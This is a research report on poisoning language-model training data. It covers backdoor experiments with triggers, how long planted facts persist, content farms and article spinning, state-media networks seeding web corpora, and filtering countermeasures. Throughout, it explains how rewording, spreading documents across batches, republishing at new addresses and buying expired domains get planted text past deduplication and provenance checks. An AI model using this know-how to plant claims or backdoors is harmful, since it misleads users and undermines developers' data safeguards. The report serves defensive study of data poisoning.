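Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded copies for all three kinds of sentence, even the reworded ones. But the model also lost those gains faster, and by step 2,000 it was at about the same level with either kind of copy.

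To measure forgetting, the researchers plotted the share of the gain that remained against the logarithm of the number of steps and used the slope as the rate of loss. At the middle checkpoint, which had trained on 500 billion tokens, the rate for copied sentences was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with paraphrases. The advantage of paraphrases was less consistent at the latest checkpoint, which had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. There the rates for copied sentences were 0.20 with identical passages and 0.18 with paraphrases, and the rates for reworded sentences were equal. For sentences that combined facts, loss was faster with paraphrases (0.19 against 0.16).

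Ten paraphrases therefore ended up having about as much effect as ten exact copies, much more than a ρ of 0.13 to 0.34 would suggest. Timing may explain part of the difference. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* tests for memory at the end of a short pass through 8.8 million tokens. Chang and colleagues ran their models for 2,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, which left much more time for the advantage of identical copies to fade.

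The later Heritage Pie experiments fit this pattern, since the advantage of identical texts shrank there too as their number grew.

Chang and colleagues also argue that each fact has a learnability threshold, a maximum interval between encounters. If the fact appears less often than that, the model loses each gain before the next encounter and never learns the fact, however long it trains. They expect the interval to vary with the fact and the rest of the data. Models also forgot faster when trained with smaller batches. If this account is right, a planted claim needs to recur often enough throughout the corpus, and writing many reworded versions would be one way to achieve that without deduplication removing them.

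### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Souly and colleagues based their finding about gibberish backdoors on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, training three for each combination of settings. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

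In the largest model's training data, the poisoned documents were on average a billion tokens apart. In a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, the size of DCLM-Baseline, the same 250 documents would be about 15 billion tokens apart. The experiments didn't test spacing that wide, and a learnability threshold could matter at that distance.

The figures also don't carry over to fluent false claims. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text and ended with the trigger and a long string of random tokens. The ordinary text and the random tokens differed between documents, so the documents would have passed a duplicate filter without rewording. A perplexity filter would probably have removed them, but the researchers left that defence to future work.

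A trigger also never appears in ordinary text, so adding more clean data doesn't teach the model a different response to it. A claim about a well-known company competes with other text about that company, and the amount of competing text grows with the corpus. A fixed number of documents may therefore not be enough to shift a belief, but the training runs by Graf and colleagues left that question open.

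The experiment in which a model switched from English to German comes a little closer to testing fluent poison. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining, and varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had trained on, rather than their share of the data. The attack needed more poisoned texts when many were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model has to be updated on the poison a certain number of separate times. If so, spreading the documents across batches would reduce the number needed.

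They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. All of these attacks used triggers, and the researchers say more complex behaviour may require more data.

### Whether the effect lasts

A planted behaviour matters to users only if it remains after all later training. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier data, but the researchers had only three cases and drew no general rule from them.

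Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors remain after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence inconclusive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues say the results suggest that a gibberish backdoor can remain after both fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences between answers. But the larger models in that study were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to last in large models, but they planted theirs after pretraining.

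Results also differ for fluent text without a trigger. The memory of Heritage Pie lasted through fine-tuning, but most of the company preferences in the largest models that Graf and colleagues trained did not. This may be because the text about the pie had no competing text and made up a much larger share of the training data.

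## Content farms: rewriting observed in practice

In the filter tests and training experiments, researchers wrote or reworded the planted text themselves. Outside these experiments, people have used software to reword other writers' articles since at least 2012, mostly to keep search engines from detecting the copies. Language models have made rewording faster and the results more fluent. By August 2026, about a quarter of the longer pages in Common Crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited, but the studies that measured this can't show how much of that text reworks an existing article.

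### Article spinning

Search engines rank a page partly by how many other pages link to it, so someone promoting a website can post articles on other sites with links to it. Posting the same article everywhere doesn't work well because Google penalises duplicate content. Spammers responded with article spinning, in which software replaces words and phrases with synonyms to turn one article into hundreds of versions.

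*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) studied The Best Spinner, a leading tool for rewording articles. It cost $77 a year, and freelancers offered to reword and post 500 articles for $5. The tool had a dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms and could run each new version through a plagiarism checker before anyone posted it. Its makers evidently understood n-gram matching, since they based the manual's recommended amount of rewording on the length of the word sequences that such checkers were thought to compare.

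The researchers spun a 482-word article under 16 combinations of settings and compared the results by their four-word sequences. Average similarity ranged from 21% to 61%, compared with 20% for unrelated articles.

That last figure is surprisingly high, because unrelated articles share hardly any four-word runs. The averages may include each article's comparison with itself. With five articles per setting, five of the 25 comparisons would then be perfect matches, giving an average of 20% even if nothing else matched. Without those self-comparisons, the average similarity between versions would be about 1% to 51%, depending on the setting. Either way, average similarity in every setting was well below the 75% or 80% threshold that corpus filters use to detect duplicates.

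The spinning tool never changed words that weren't in its dictionary, so the researchers obtained the dictionary and compared articles using only the words missing from it. Versions of the same article then scored between 75% and 98%, and unrelated articles scored 28%. This method wouldn't work on text rewritten by a language model, because the model has no fixed list of words that it leaves unchanged.

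The researchers then looked for spun text on 797 wikis that anyone could edit. They had found the wikis by paying a seller to post links and collecting the addresses the seller used. Of about 633,000 English pages from December 2012, 32% were exact copies of other pages and 36% were spun. On GoArticles, a large article directory, about 7% of the pages were spun.

The 36% applies only to wikis that spammers were already using, and it includes some pages that were hardly reworded. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found no unrelated articles grouped together, but 27 of 72 pairs from the wikis were mostly duplicate text with a different title or footer.

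Over 80% of the groups of spun pages on the wikis had nine pages or fewer. But one campaign, spread over 228 domains, had 716 pages, nearly three times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. The spammers weren't interested in language models, which barely existed in 2012. Almost every spun page on the wikis contained links, which suggests the purpose was to promote other sites.

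### From synonym tools to chatbots

Synonym swapping often produces awkward sentences, but a chatbot can rewrite a whole article in good English. In *Plagiarism-Bot?* (August 2023), Brewster, Wang and Palmer of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that 37 websites were using chatbots to rewrite news from outlets such as CNN, The New York Times and Reuters without credit. Some of the sites seemed to find, rewrite and publish articles with no human involvement.

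One article, which a chatbot had rewritten from a New York Times profile of an American football player, ended with the chatbot's remark that it had tried to make the text "Google-friendly". The opening still contained phrases from the original, such as "passion for music".

NewsGuard ran 43 rewritten articles through Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which compares text with billions of web pages. The checker couldn't identify the source of 34 of them (79%), and it rated 10 of those 34 as free of plagiarism. Grammarly replied that the tool can detect text copied word for word.

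NewsGuard doesn't report testing unaltered copies of the same articles, so the checker may have missed some rewrites because its index didn't include the source, not because of the rewording. The result is still what we would expect from a tool that matches wording.

The number of sites is a poor measure of how common the practice was, because NewsGuard found all 37 through chatbot error messages in their articles, such as an apology for being unable to rewrite a headline. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, pointed out that an owner can easily avoid this by searching articles for the usual phrases before publishing. NewsGuard had therefore found only sites with careless owners, and it estimated that there were hundreds or thousands more.

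The 79% figure has the same problem. A more careful owner could run each article through a plagiarism checker and rewrite any that matched again, as users of spinning software did a decade earlier. The failure rate for such sites might be higher.

### More than 3,000 content farms

NewsGuard (2026) announced in March that it had identified 3,006 AI content farms with Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. Their method didn't depend on mistakes by site owners. The software flags news and information sites, then NewsGuard's analysts review them and remove false positives. To count as a content farm, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written text, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an average reader like the work of human journalists.

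The count of content farm sites had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. At that rate, it would roughly double again by December 2026. Many of the sites exist to earn advertising money, but NewsGuard links 358 to a pro-Russian propaganda operation.

The rise from 37 to 3,006 doesn't measure growth in rewriting. The 2023 report counted sites that reworded other outlets' articles, whereas the 2026 criteria apply regardless of where the content comes from, so a site that invents its stories also qualifies. One of NewsGuard's examples is a false report that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship, but the company is not a sponsor. NewsGuard and Pangram sell their data and software, so both have a commercial interest in the problem. The announcement gives no error rate for the list.

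### How much of the web language models have written

Four studies published in 2026 give a wider view. All of them used Common Crawl, but they counted different things:

- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between 2019 and 2026. They counted pages that a language model had written or edited.
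- Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers 490,000 English pages from 49 crawls.
- Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* looks only at articles, which it sorts by publication date. Graphite is a marketing agency.
- He, Govindan and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole English-language sites by testing 15 pages from each.

| Study | What it counts | AI share | False alarms on older human text |
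|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 crawl | 24% | 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, before correction |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 crawl | 10% | About 1% of pages |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% | 1.4% to 1.8% of articles, depending on the detector |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | English sites, January to July 2026 | 20.9% | 0.12% of sites |

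Much of the variation comes from whether a study counts only new pages or all pages, many of which people wrote before chatbots existed. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 10% of all pages in the July 2026 crawl, but in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, though, and they may not be typical.

The studies also report different trends. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had been rising faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because the share of all pages keeps rising as new pages join the old ones, and many AI-written pages aren't articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, forecast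 in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. All the figures are far below that forecast.

Detector errors matter because a detector flags some human pages and misses some AI pages. If it flags a share f of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of the human pages, the true AI share θ is:

θ = (f − e) / (s − e)

If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 72.5% of the AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

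They could measure false alarms well, because almost anything the detector flagged in a crawl from before 2022 was a mistake. The share of AI pages it catches is much harder to measure, since nobody has a list of which web pages AI wrote, so the researchers used collections of labelled text. Their main detector caught 66% to 100% of AI text in the English collections, but only 36% in other languages. A second detector, used on pages containing English, was hardly better than chance on real web pages. The 24% estimate therefore depends heavily on one detector and on the assumption that it catches web text about as well as test text. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow, partly because pages on the same site tend to be similar.

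Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8%, while Pew put it at 10% of English pages, although both used the same main detector on the same archive. Correcting Pew's figure for a detector that catches 72.5% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones raises it only to about 13%. Pew may have used a stricter cutoff that missed more AI text. It also analysed the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which can include menus, whereas Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and left out short pages. Neither study shows how much each difference contributes to the gap.

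The detector used by He, Govindan and colleagues very rarely flagged a whole site wrongly, but it flagged none of the test sites they made with the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so they treat 20.9% as a lower bound. The figure covers only sites with 15 suitable pages, and relatively few sites in the sample dated from 2026.

None of these figures measures rewording. He, Govindan and colleagues tested their method on 328 human-written sites whose pages had been rewritten by language models, and it classified no more than three of the sites as machine-written in any trial. They wanted this result because they were looking for sites with little human input, but it means that a site full of rewritten news could easily be missing from the 20.9%. Graphite tested its detectors on articles that models wrote from 100-word summaries, so its error rates may not apply to reworded articles.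 The count by Visokay and colleagues includes AI-edited text and probably captures more rewording, but it doesn't distinguish a stolen article from one whose author used a chatbot to improve the grammar.

### What the owners gain

The best evidence of motive is how the sites earn money. He, Govindan and colleagues found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample and 59.9% of the others. Many belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics.

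Some owners run many sites. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts, on subjects as narrow as eggs, under the names of invented authors. Another 32 sites had identical designs, carried no adverts, and linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings, which is much the same business that article spinners were in.

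### Search engines' rules and their effect

Google's rules cover both synonym tools and chatbots. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse". According to Search Engine Journal, this policy replaced and broadened an earlier rule against "spammy automatically generated content".

Google's current policy prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, without helping users. Its examples include using AI to generate pages that add no value, and copying other sites' content and disguising it with synonyms, translation or similar techniques. A separate rule on scraping covers copied pages with only slight changes. The policy is based on the pages' purpose and value to readers, so it allows a useful page written by a chatbot. Google's general definition of spam now also includes attempts to manipulate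 the AI-generated answers in its search results.

A site that breaks these rules may rank lower or disappear from Google's results, but it stays online, where Common Crawl and other crawlers can still save it.

Evidence that the rules work is indirect. In October 2025, Axios reported Graphite's finding that AI had generated only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search, and that these tended to rank lower than human-written ones. The AI share of new articles is much higher, but search results also include older articles, and new sites with few links rank poorly anyway, so the gap may have little to do with the 2024 policy. Content farms still appear in Google News and in Google Discover, its feed of recommended articles, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

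Bing seems to rank machine-written sites about as high as other sites. When He, Govindan and colleagues ran 10,000 how-to searches in 2025, 43.8% returned at least one machine-written site among the top ten results. The median rank of machine-written sites was 12, compared with 11 for the rest. None of these measurements compares results before and after a change in policy, or separates reworded pages from other AI-written ones.

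### From the web to a training corpus

A content farm's articles become training data only if a crawler saves them and a developer's filters keep them. NewsGuard tested neither step. A plagiarism checker looks for matching passages in a large index, whereas most corpus filters compare whole documents and require far more overlap. Rewritten articles that share too little wording with their sources for a plagiarism checker to flag would probably pass a MinHash filter too, but they would still have to pass the other filters.

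He, Govindan and colleagues come closer to testing those later steps. All the sites in their main sample were already in Common Crawl. Before running the detector, they discarded every page that failed the quality rules written for Dolma. They classified a site only if at least 15 pages remained, so each of the 8,526 sites they identified as machine-written had at least that many pages that passed the rules. However, they weren't building a corpus and didn't run a quality classifier or look for duplicates across different sites, so the share of these pages that would reach a finished corpus is unknown.

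A developer that favours well-connected domains would probably collect less AI-written or AI-edited text. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how well other important domains link to them. In August 2026, such text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes most small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the most connected group.

Filtering by source does not depend on an article's wording. NewsGuard offers its data to AI companies as well as advertisers, and a developer who blocked the listed sites would remove their articles however thoroughly a chatbot had rewritten them.

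## Provenance checks and text republished under new addresses

A provenance check that blocks a content farm's address will miss the same articles republished on an unlisted site. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large web corpus for pages whose wording matched news coordinated by the Chinese state. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news domain.

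### What the checks examine

Developers can check a page's source in several ways:

- A list of blocked addresses removes pages from particular domains, or pages whose addresses contain particular words.
- A reputation score rates a whole domain, for instance by how many well-connected sites link to it.
- A list of trusted sources admits only pages from approved domains.
- A stored hash confirms that a page is identical to the version the developers originally collected.

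The address lists in *Olmo 3* mainly block spam and pornography, so they may not block a government's news site. FineWeb's filters evidently let such sites through. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 8.26 million English pages from state-controlled Russian outlets in the finished corpus.

Checks of this kind also apply to the site that hosts a text, not to its author. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through a pipeline that included address lists, each comment passed or failed the address check based on the host site's address.

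### A story that changes address

Suppose a developer blocks a propaganda site called the Coast Bulletin, which has published the false claim "Foreign agents paid Harwick council to switch off the lighthouse." A month-old site called the Harwick Morning Post then publishes its own version: "Before Harwick's light went dark, money from abroad had reached several councillors."

| Check | Coast Bulletin | Harwick Morning Post |
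|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses | Removes the page | Finds no entry for the site |
| Domain reputation | Gives a low score | Has little record to score |
| Trusted sources | Excludes the page | Excludes the page, along with every other unlisted site |
| Stored hash | Confirms the page is unchanged | Confirms the page is unchanged |

Only the list of trusted sources stops the second version, but it would also exclude most of the web and would fail if an approved site republished the story.

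A site that republishes a blocked article may not need to reword it. In *Olmo 3*, the address check runs before deduplication, so the blocked page has already been removed when the software looks for copies. A word-for-word copy at a new address would have nothing to match.

Rewording helps the story get past filters when ten new sites carry it, because it keeps their versions from matching one another. It would also help the story get through if a developer kept the blocked pages and used n-grams to compare the rest of the corpus with them.

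### When a trusted address changes hands

A site can also change after developers have decided to trust it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with ten datasets, most of them collections of captioned images. These datasets contain web addresses instead of images, so each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, someone else can buy it and put up different images.

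The researchers calculated that someone buying expired domains could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. They bought some of these domains, logged the requests, and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

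The researchers replaced just 1,000 of the 400 million images in a dataset and trained an image model on it. The model then misclassified the image they had targeted 60% of the time.

Wikipedia has a related weakness because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. If a snapshot captures a false edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even if volunteers remove it from the live site minutes later. Without editing any articles, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could plant text in 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, and in a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They expect bans and editing limits to keep real attacks well below these rates.

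After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, those responsible for six of the datasets began to publish hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. They told Wikipedia about the weakness and suggested saving articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that moderators could correct it.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

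Hashes are less useful for text corpora. Common Crawl distributes the pages it has saved, so developers don't need to download them again, and checking a hash can't detect text that was already false when the crawler saved it. Carlini and colleagues write that for corpora of this kind, "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best." They suggest accepting only content that appears on many sites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. An operator who already runs hundreds of sites could meet that condition by publishing a reworded version of the same text on each.

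### Networks that republish news

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on sites that appear independent, and writes no news of its own.

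The EU has blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported in April 2026 that content from sanctioned outlets persists through the Pravda network. A developer who blocks the original outlets may therefore still collect their articles from Pravda sites. Claims from these outlets can also reach sites that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites.

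CopyCop relies more on rewriting. The security company Recorded Future uses this name for Storm-1516, the operation that NewsGuard links to 358 content farms. Recorded Future (2024) found that the operators had very likely copied articles from legitimate news sites and used generative AI to add a political slant. Some articles still contained traces of the instructions given to the model.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that CopyCop's operators had set up more than 300 new sites in 2025 by September. They appeared to be running modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers, so no AI company could close their accounts. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that several organisations attribute Storm-1516 to Russian state actors.

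Much of what CopyCop publishes is rewritten ordinary news. Recorded Future found that only six of 35 sites aimed at American readers had carried the operation's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished news from American and international sources. Recorded Future believes sites often stay dormant or post AI-generated articles until the operators need them for a fabricated story. Bloomberg has identified more than 190 such stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

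This pattern makes a blocklist hard to maintain, because a site may look like a local newspaper for months before it publishes anything false. But two of CopyCop's new addresses at first carried sites identical to ones it had used during the 2024 French elections, and ordinary deduplication could catch such copies if both versions were in the corpus.

Bloomberg obtained 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the documents, which describe Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One plan called for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. For Armenia, the company created at least three sites, which a hosting provider later blocked. The documents are good evidence of the company's intent,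 but proposals to a sponsor do little to show that the method works.

### Training data or live search

A chatbot can repeat false claims from these networks either because the model learned them in training or because the chatbot found them through a web search while answering. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, coined the term "LLM grooming" for attempts to influence models by flooding the web with propaganda.

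In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as a finding about training, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard refers to "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through search.

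Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mostly because reliable pages are scarce. They call a subject that credible sources hardly cover a data void, where a search returns whatever else exists. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

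Those citations came from 34 answers, 14 of them to questions that NewsGuard had used and 20 to questions about details found only in Pravda stories. The researchers had expected that a successful grooming campaign would produce citations across all kinds of question. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to dispute it.

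The shortage of citations is better evidence about search than about training. A model that learned a claim in training has no page to link to, so the influence would appear as a changed answer with no Pravda citation. The low rate of false answers is evidence against a strong effect through either search or training, at least for these questions. Both explanations can be true, since a network can deliberately fill a data void or invent a subject that nobody else has covered.

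A later test, limited to subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, found much higher rates. In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. Possible reasons for the gap between this result and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found include the choice of questions and the counting of answers that repeated a claim without endorsing it.

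Search almost certainly explains at least some of these answers. One question was whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village, a claim Russian state media published in July 2026. The test took place soon afterwards, and a model can't have learned the claim from training data that predates it.

The same study excluded 191 source sites from Claude's search, which cut the number of answers for which the search returned one of those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims could have come from other sites that had republished them, from training, or from the wording of the question. The sample is also too small to rule out a real difference.

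Tests of search-enabled chatbots therefore can't settle the dispute. A citation shows that a search found the page, but not whether earlier training made the model more likely to accept its claims. A missing citation doesn't rule out a search, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing what it found. Turning off search would rule it out as a cause, but researchers would still need to know what was in the training data.

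### Searching the corpora for state media

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, citing experiments in which Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor. But that backdoor made models output gibberish rather than repeat a false claim, and developers discard most of Common Crawl before training.

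The lab then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentences of known articles to see whether the model could complete them. It reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The model couldn't reproduce text from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The test couldn't cover the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

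DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as evidence that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in the training data. That is true, but the model might also have trained on those pages without being able to recite them, as happened with nearly all the artificial passages in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*. Recitation is an especially poor test for reworded propaganda, because a model may learn the claim without learning any fixed wording. The RT result has a different weakness, since the model could have learned the article from another site that had copied it.

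Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for the web addresses of state media outlets in 173 countries. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing copies repeated across crawls. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but a much larger share in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages.

The share of English state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the latest part of that rise to publishers blocking web crawlers, since pages from editorially independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, fell far more than pages from controlled ones. The audit counts pages only at the outlets' own addresses, so it misses articles republished on other sites.

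### Tracing Chinese state news by its wording

Waight and colleagues searched for the text itself. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that promotes official ideology. They compared these with 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a corpus its developers had already cleaned and deduplicated.

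The software counted every run of five words in each document, then compared the counts using cosine similarity, which here measures shared wording rather than meaning. The researchers treated a score of 0.2 or above as a match because web pages often surround a copied article with adverts and other text.

This threshold allows far more rewording than a duplicate filter's. If two texts are the same length and no five-word run occurs twice in either, a cosine of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their runs, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.11. Under the random-change model, a copy would still match with about 27% of its words changed.

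The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Human reviewers generally suspected copying in the matched pairs. But a page that quotes a government statement to criticise it could also match, so the rate doesn't measure support for the government.

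Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking all of those domains would have left the other 88% in the corpus. According to the researchers' web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, two of the five collections in CulturaX lack reliable address records, so address checks would be difficult to apply to them. The audit would miss translations and thorough rewrites, which share too few five-word runs with their sources.

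Waight and colleagues looked for the same text in five commercial models by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models complete the state media phrases at substantially higher rates.

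The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or general Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

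The comparison with other state news separates the effect of the scripts from that of the subject. But the added text came in bulk at the end of the model's training, and the researchers don't know how closely this resembles commercial training.

For commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers across languages. Reviewers saw pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the language of the question. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. This is consistent with an influence from training data, though Chinese writing that the state did not influence could also be more favourable to China than English writing.

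The study is good evidence that state media can influence models through training, even when the text reaches the corpus from unofficial sites. It is weaker evidence about Pravda. Chinese newspapers had been printing government scripts for years before developers built CulturaX, and the government also censors competing accounts. The English Pravda site had barely entered Common Crawl before 2025, and its claims about Ukraine compete with extensive independent reporting.

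## Countermeasures that look at meaning, authorship or source

A filter that compares meaning finds many copies that n-gram filters miss, but it also deletes pages that aren't copies. In one large corpus, a check of the most similar pairs found that more than a third were not duplicates. Filters can instead check authorship, but the best detectors of AI-written text miss about a third of it after paraphrasing. Developers can also rewrite web text before training on it. In the only direct test of this, rewriting destroyed most backdoor triggers but left about two thirds of the planted claims.

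### Semantic deduplication

Semantic deduplication removes documents whose embeddings are very close together. Many versions follow the method that Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SemDeDup*:

1. Turn every document into an embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings into thousands of clusters, so that texts with similar content end up together.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
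4. Treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates, and keep one document from each group.

Clustering makes the method practical because the software compares documents only within the same cluster. With 50,000 clusters of equal size, it makes only one in 50,000 of the possible comparisons, but it misses copies that fall in different clusters.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on C4 with small language models. A model trained on the 80% of documents their filter kept did as well as one trained on the 96% kept by Lee and colleagues' near-duplicate method. At strict settings, the filter removed pages built from one template, with only a name or a place changed. At looser settings, it also removed different advertisements for the same brand of shoes.

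The paper's threshold was set by hand to reach a target dataset size. That makes sense for saving computing time, but it doesn't establish which pairs are copies. The paper also notes that the method doesn't address misleading data. A false article that resembles nothing else in the corpus would stay.

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger application of semantic deduplication, to an English corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from Common Crawl. MinHash cut the collection from 23.3 billion documents to 8 billion, and semantic deduplication then removed another 1.55 billion. Many of these were template pages, such as tax calculators for different places, or pages that a crawler had saved twice with small changes in between. Models trained without the semantic step did worse, so developers have a reason to adopt it even if they aren't considering poisoning.

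To measure the errors, the CuraWeb developers had GPT-4o label pairs at different levels of similarity. Because so many matches were wrong, they replaced the usual threshold with a points system. Each match adds points to a document's score, and the filter removes the document only if the score exceeds 10, which takes more than one match.

| Cosine similarity | Matches that weren't duplicates | Points per match | Errors with the points system |
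|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 37.5% | 8 | 28.0% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 42.2% | 6 | 23.1% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 65.8% | 4 | 35.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% | 2 | 44.4% |

The points system should work better against planted text than against a single stolen article. If an attacker plants 250 reworded copies, each has up to 249 others it could match, whereas an article and its only rewrite would both stay in the corpus.

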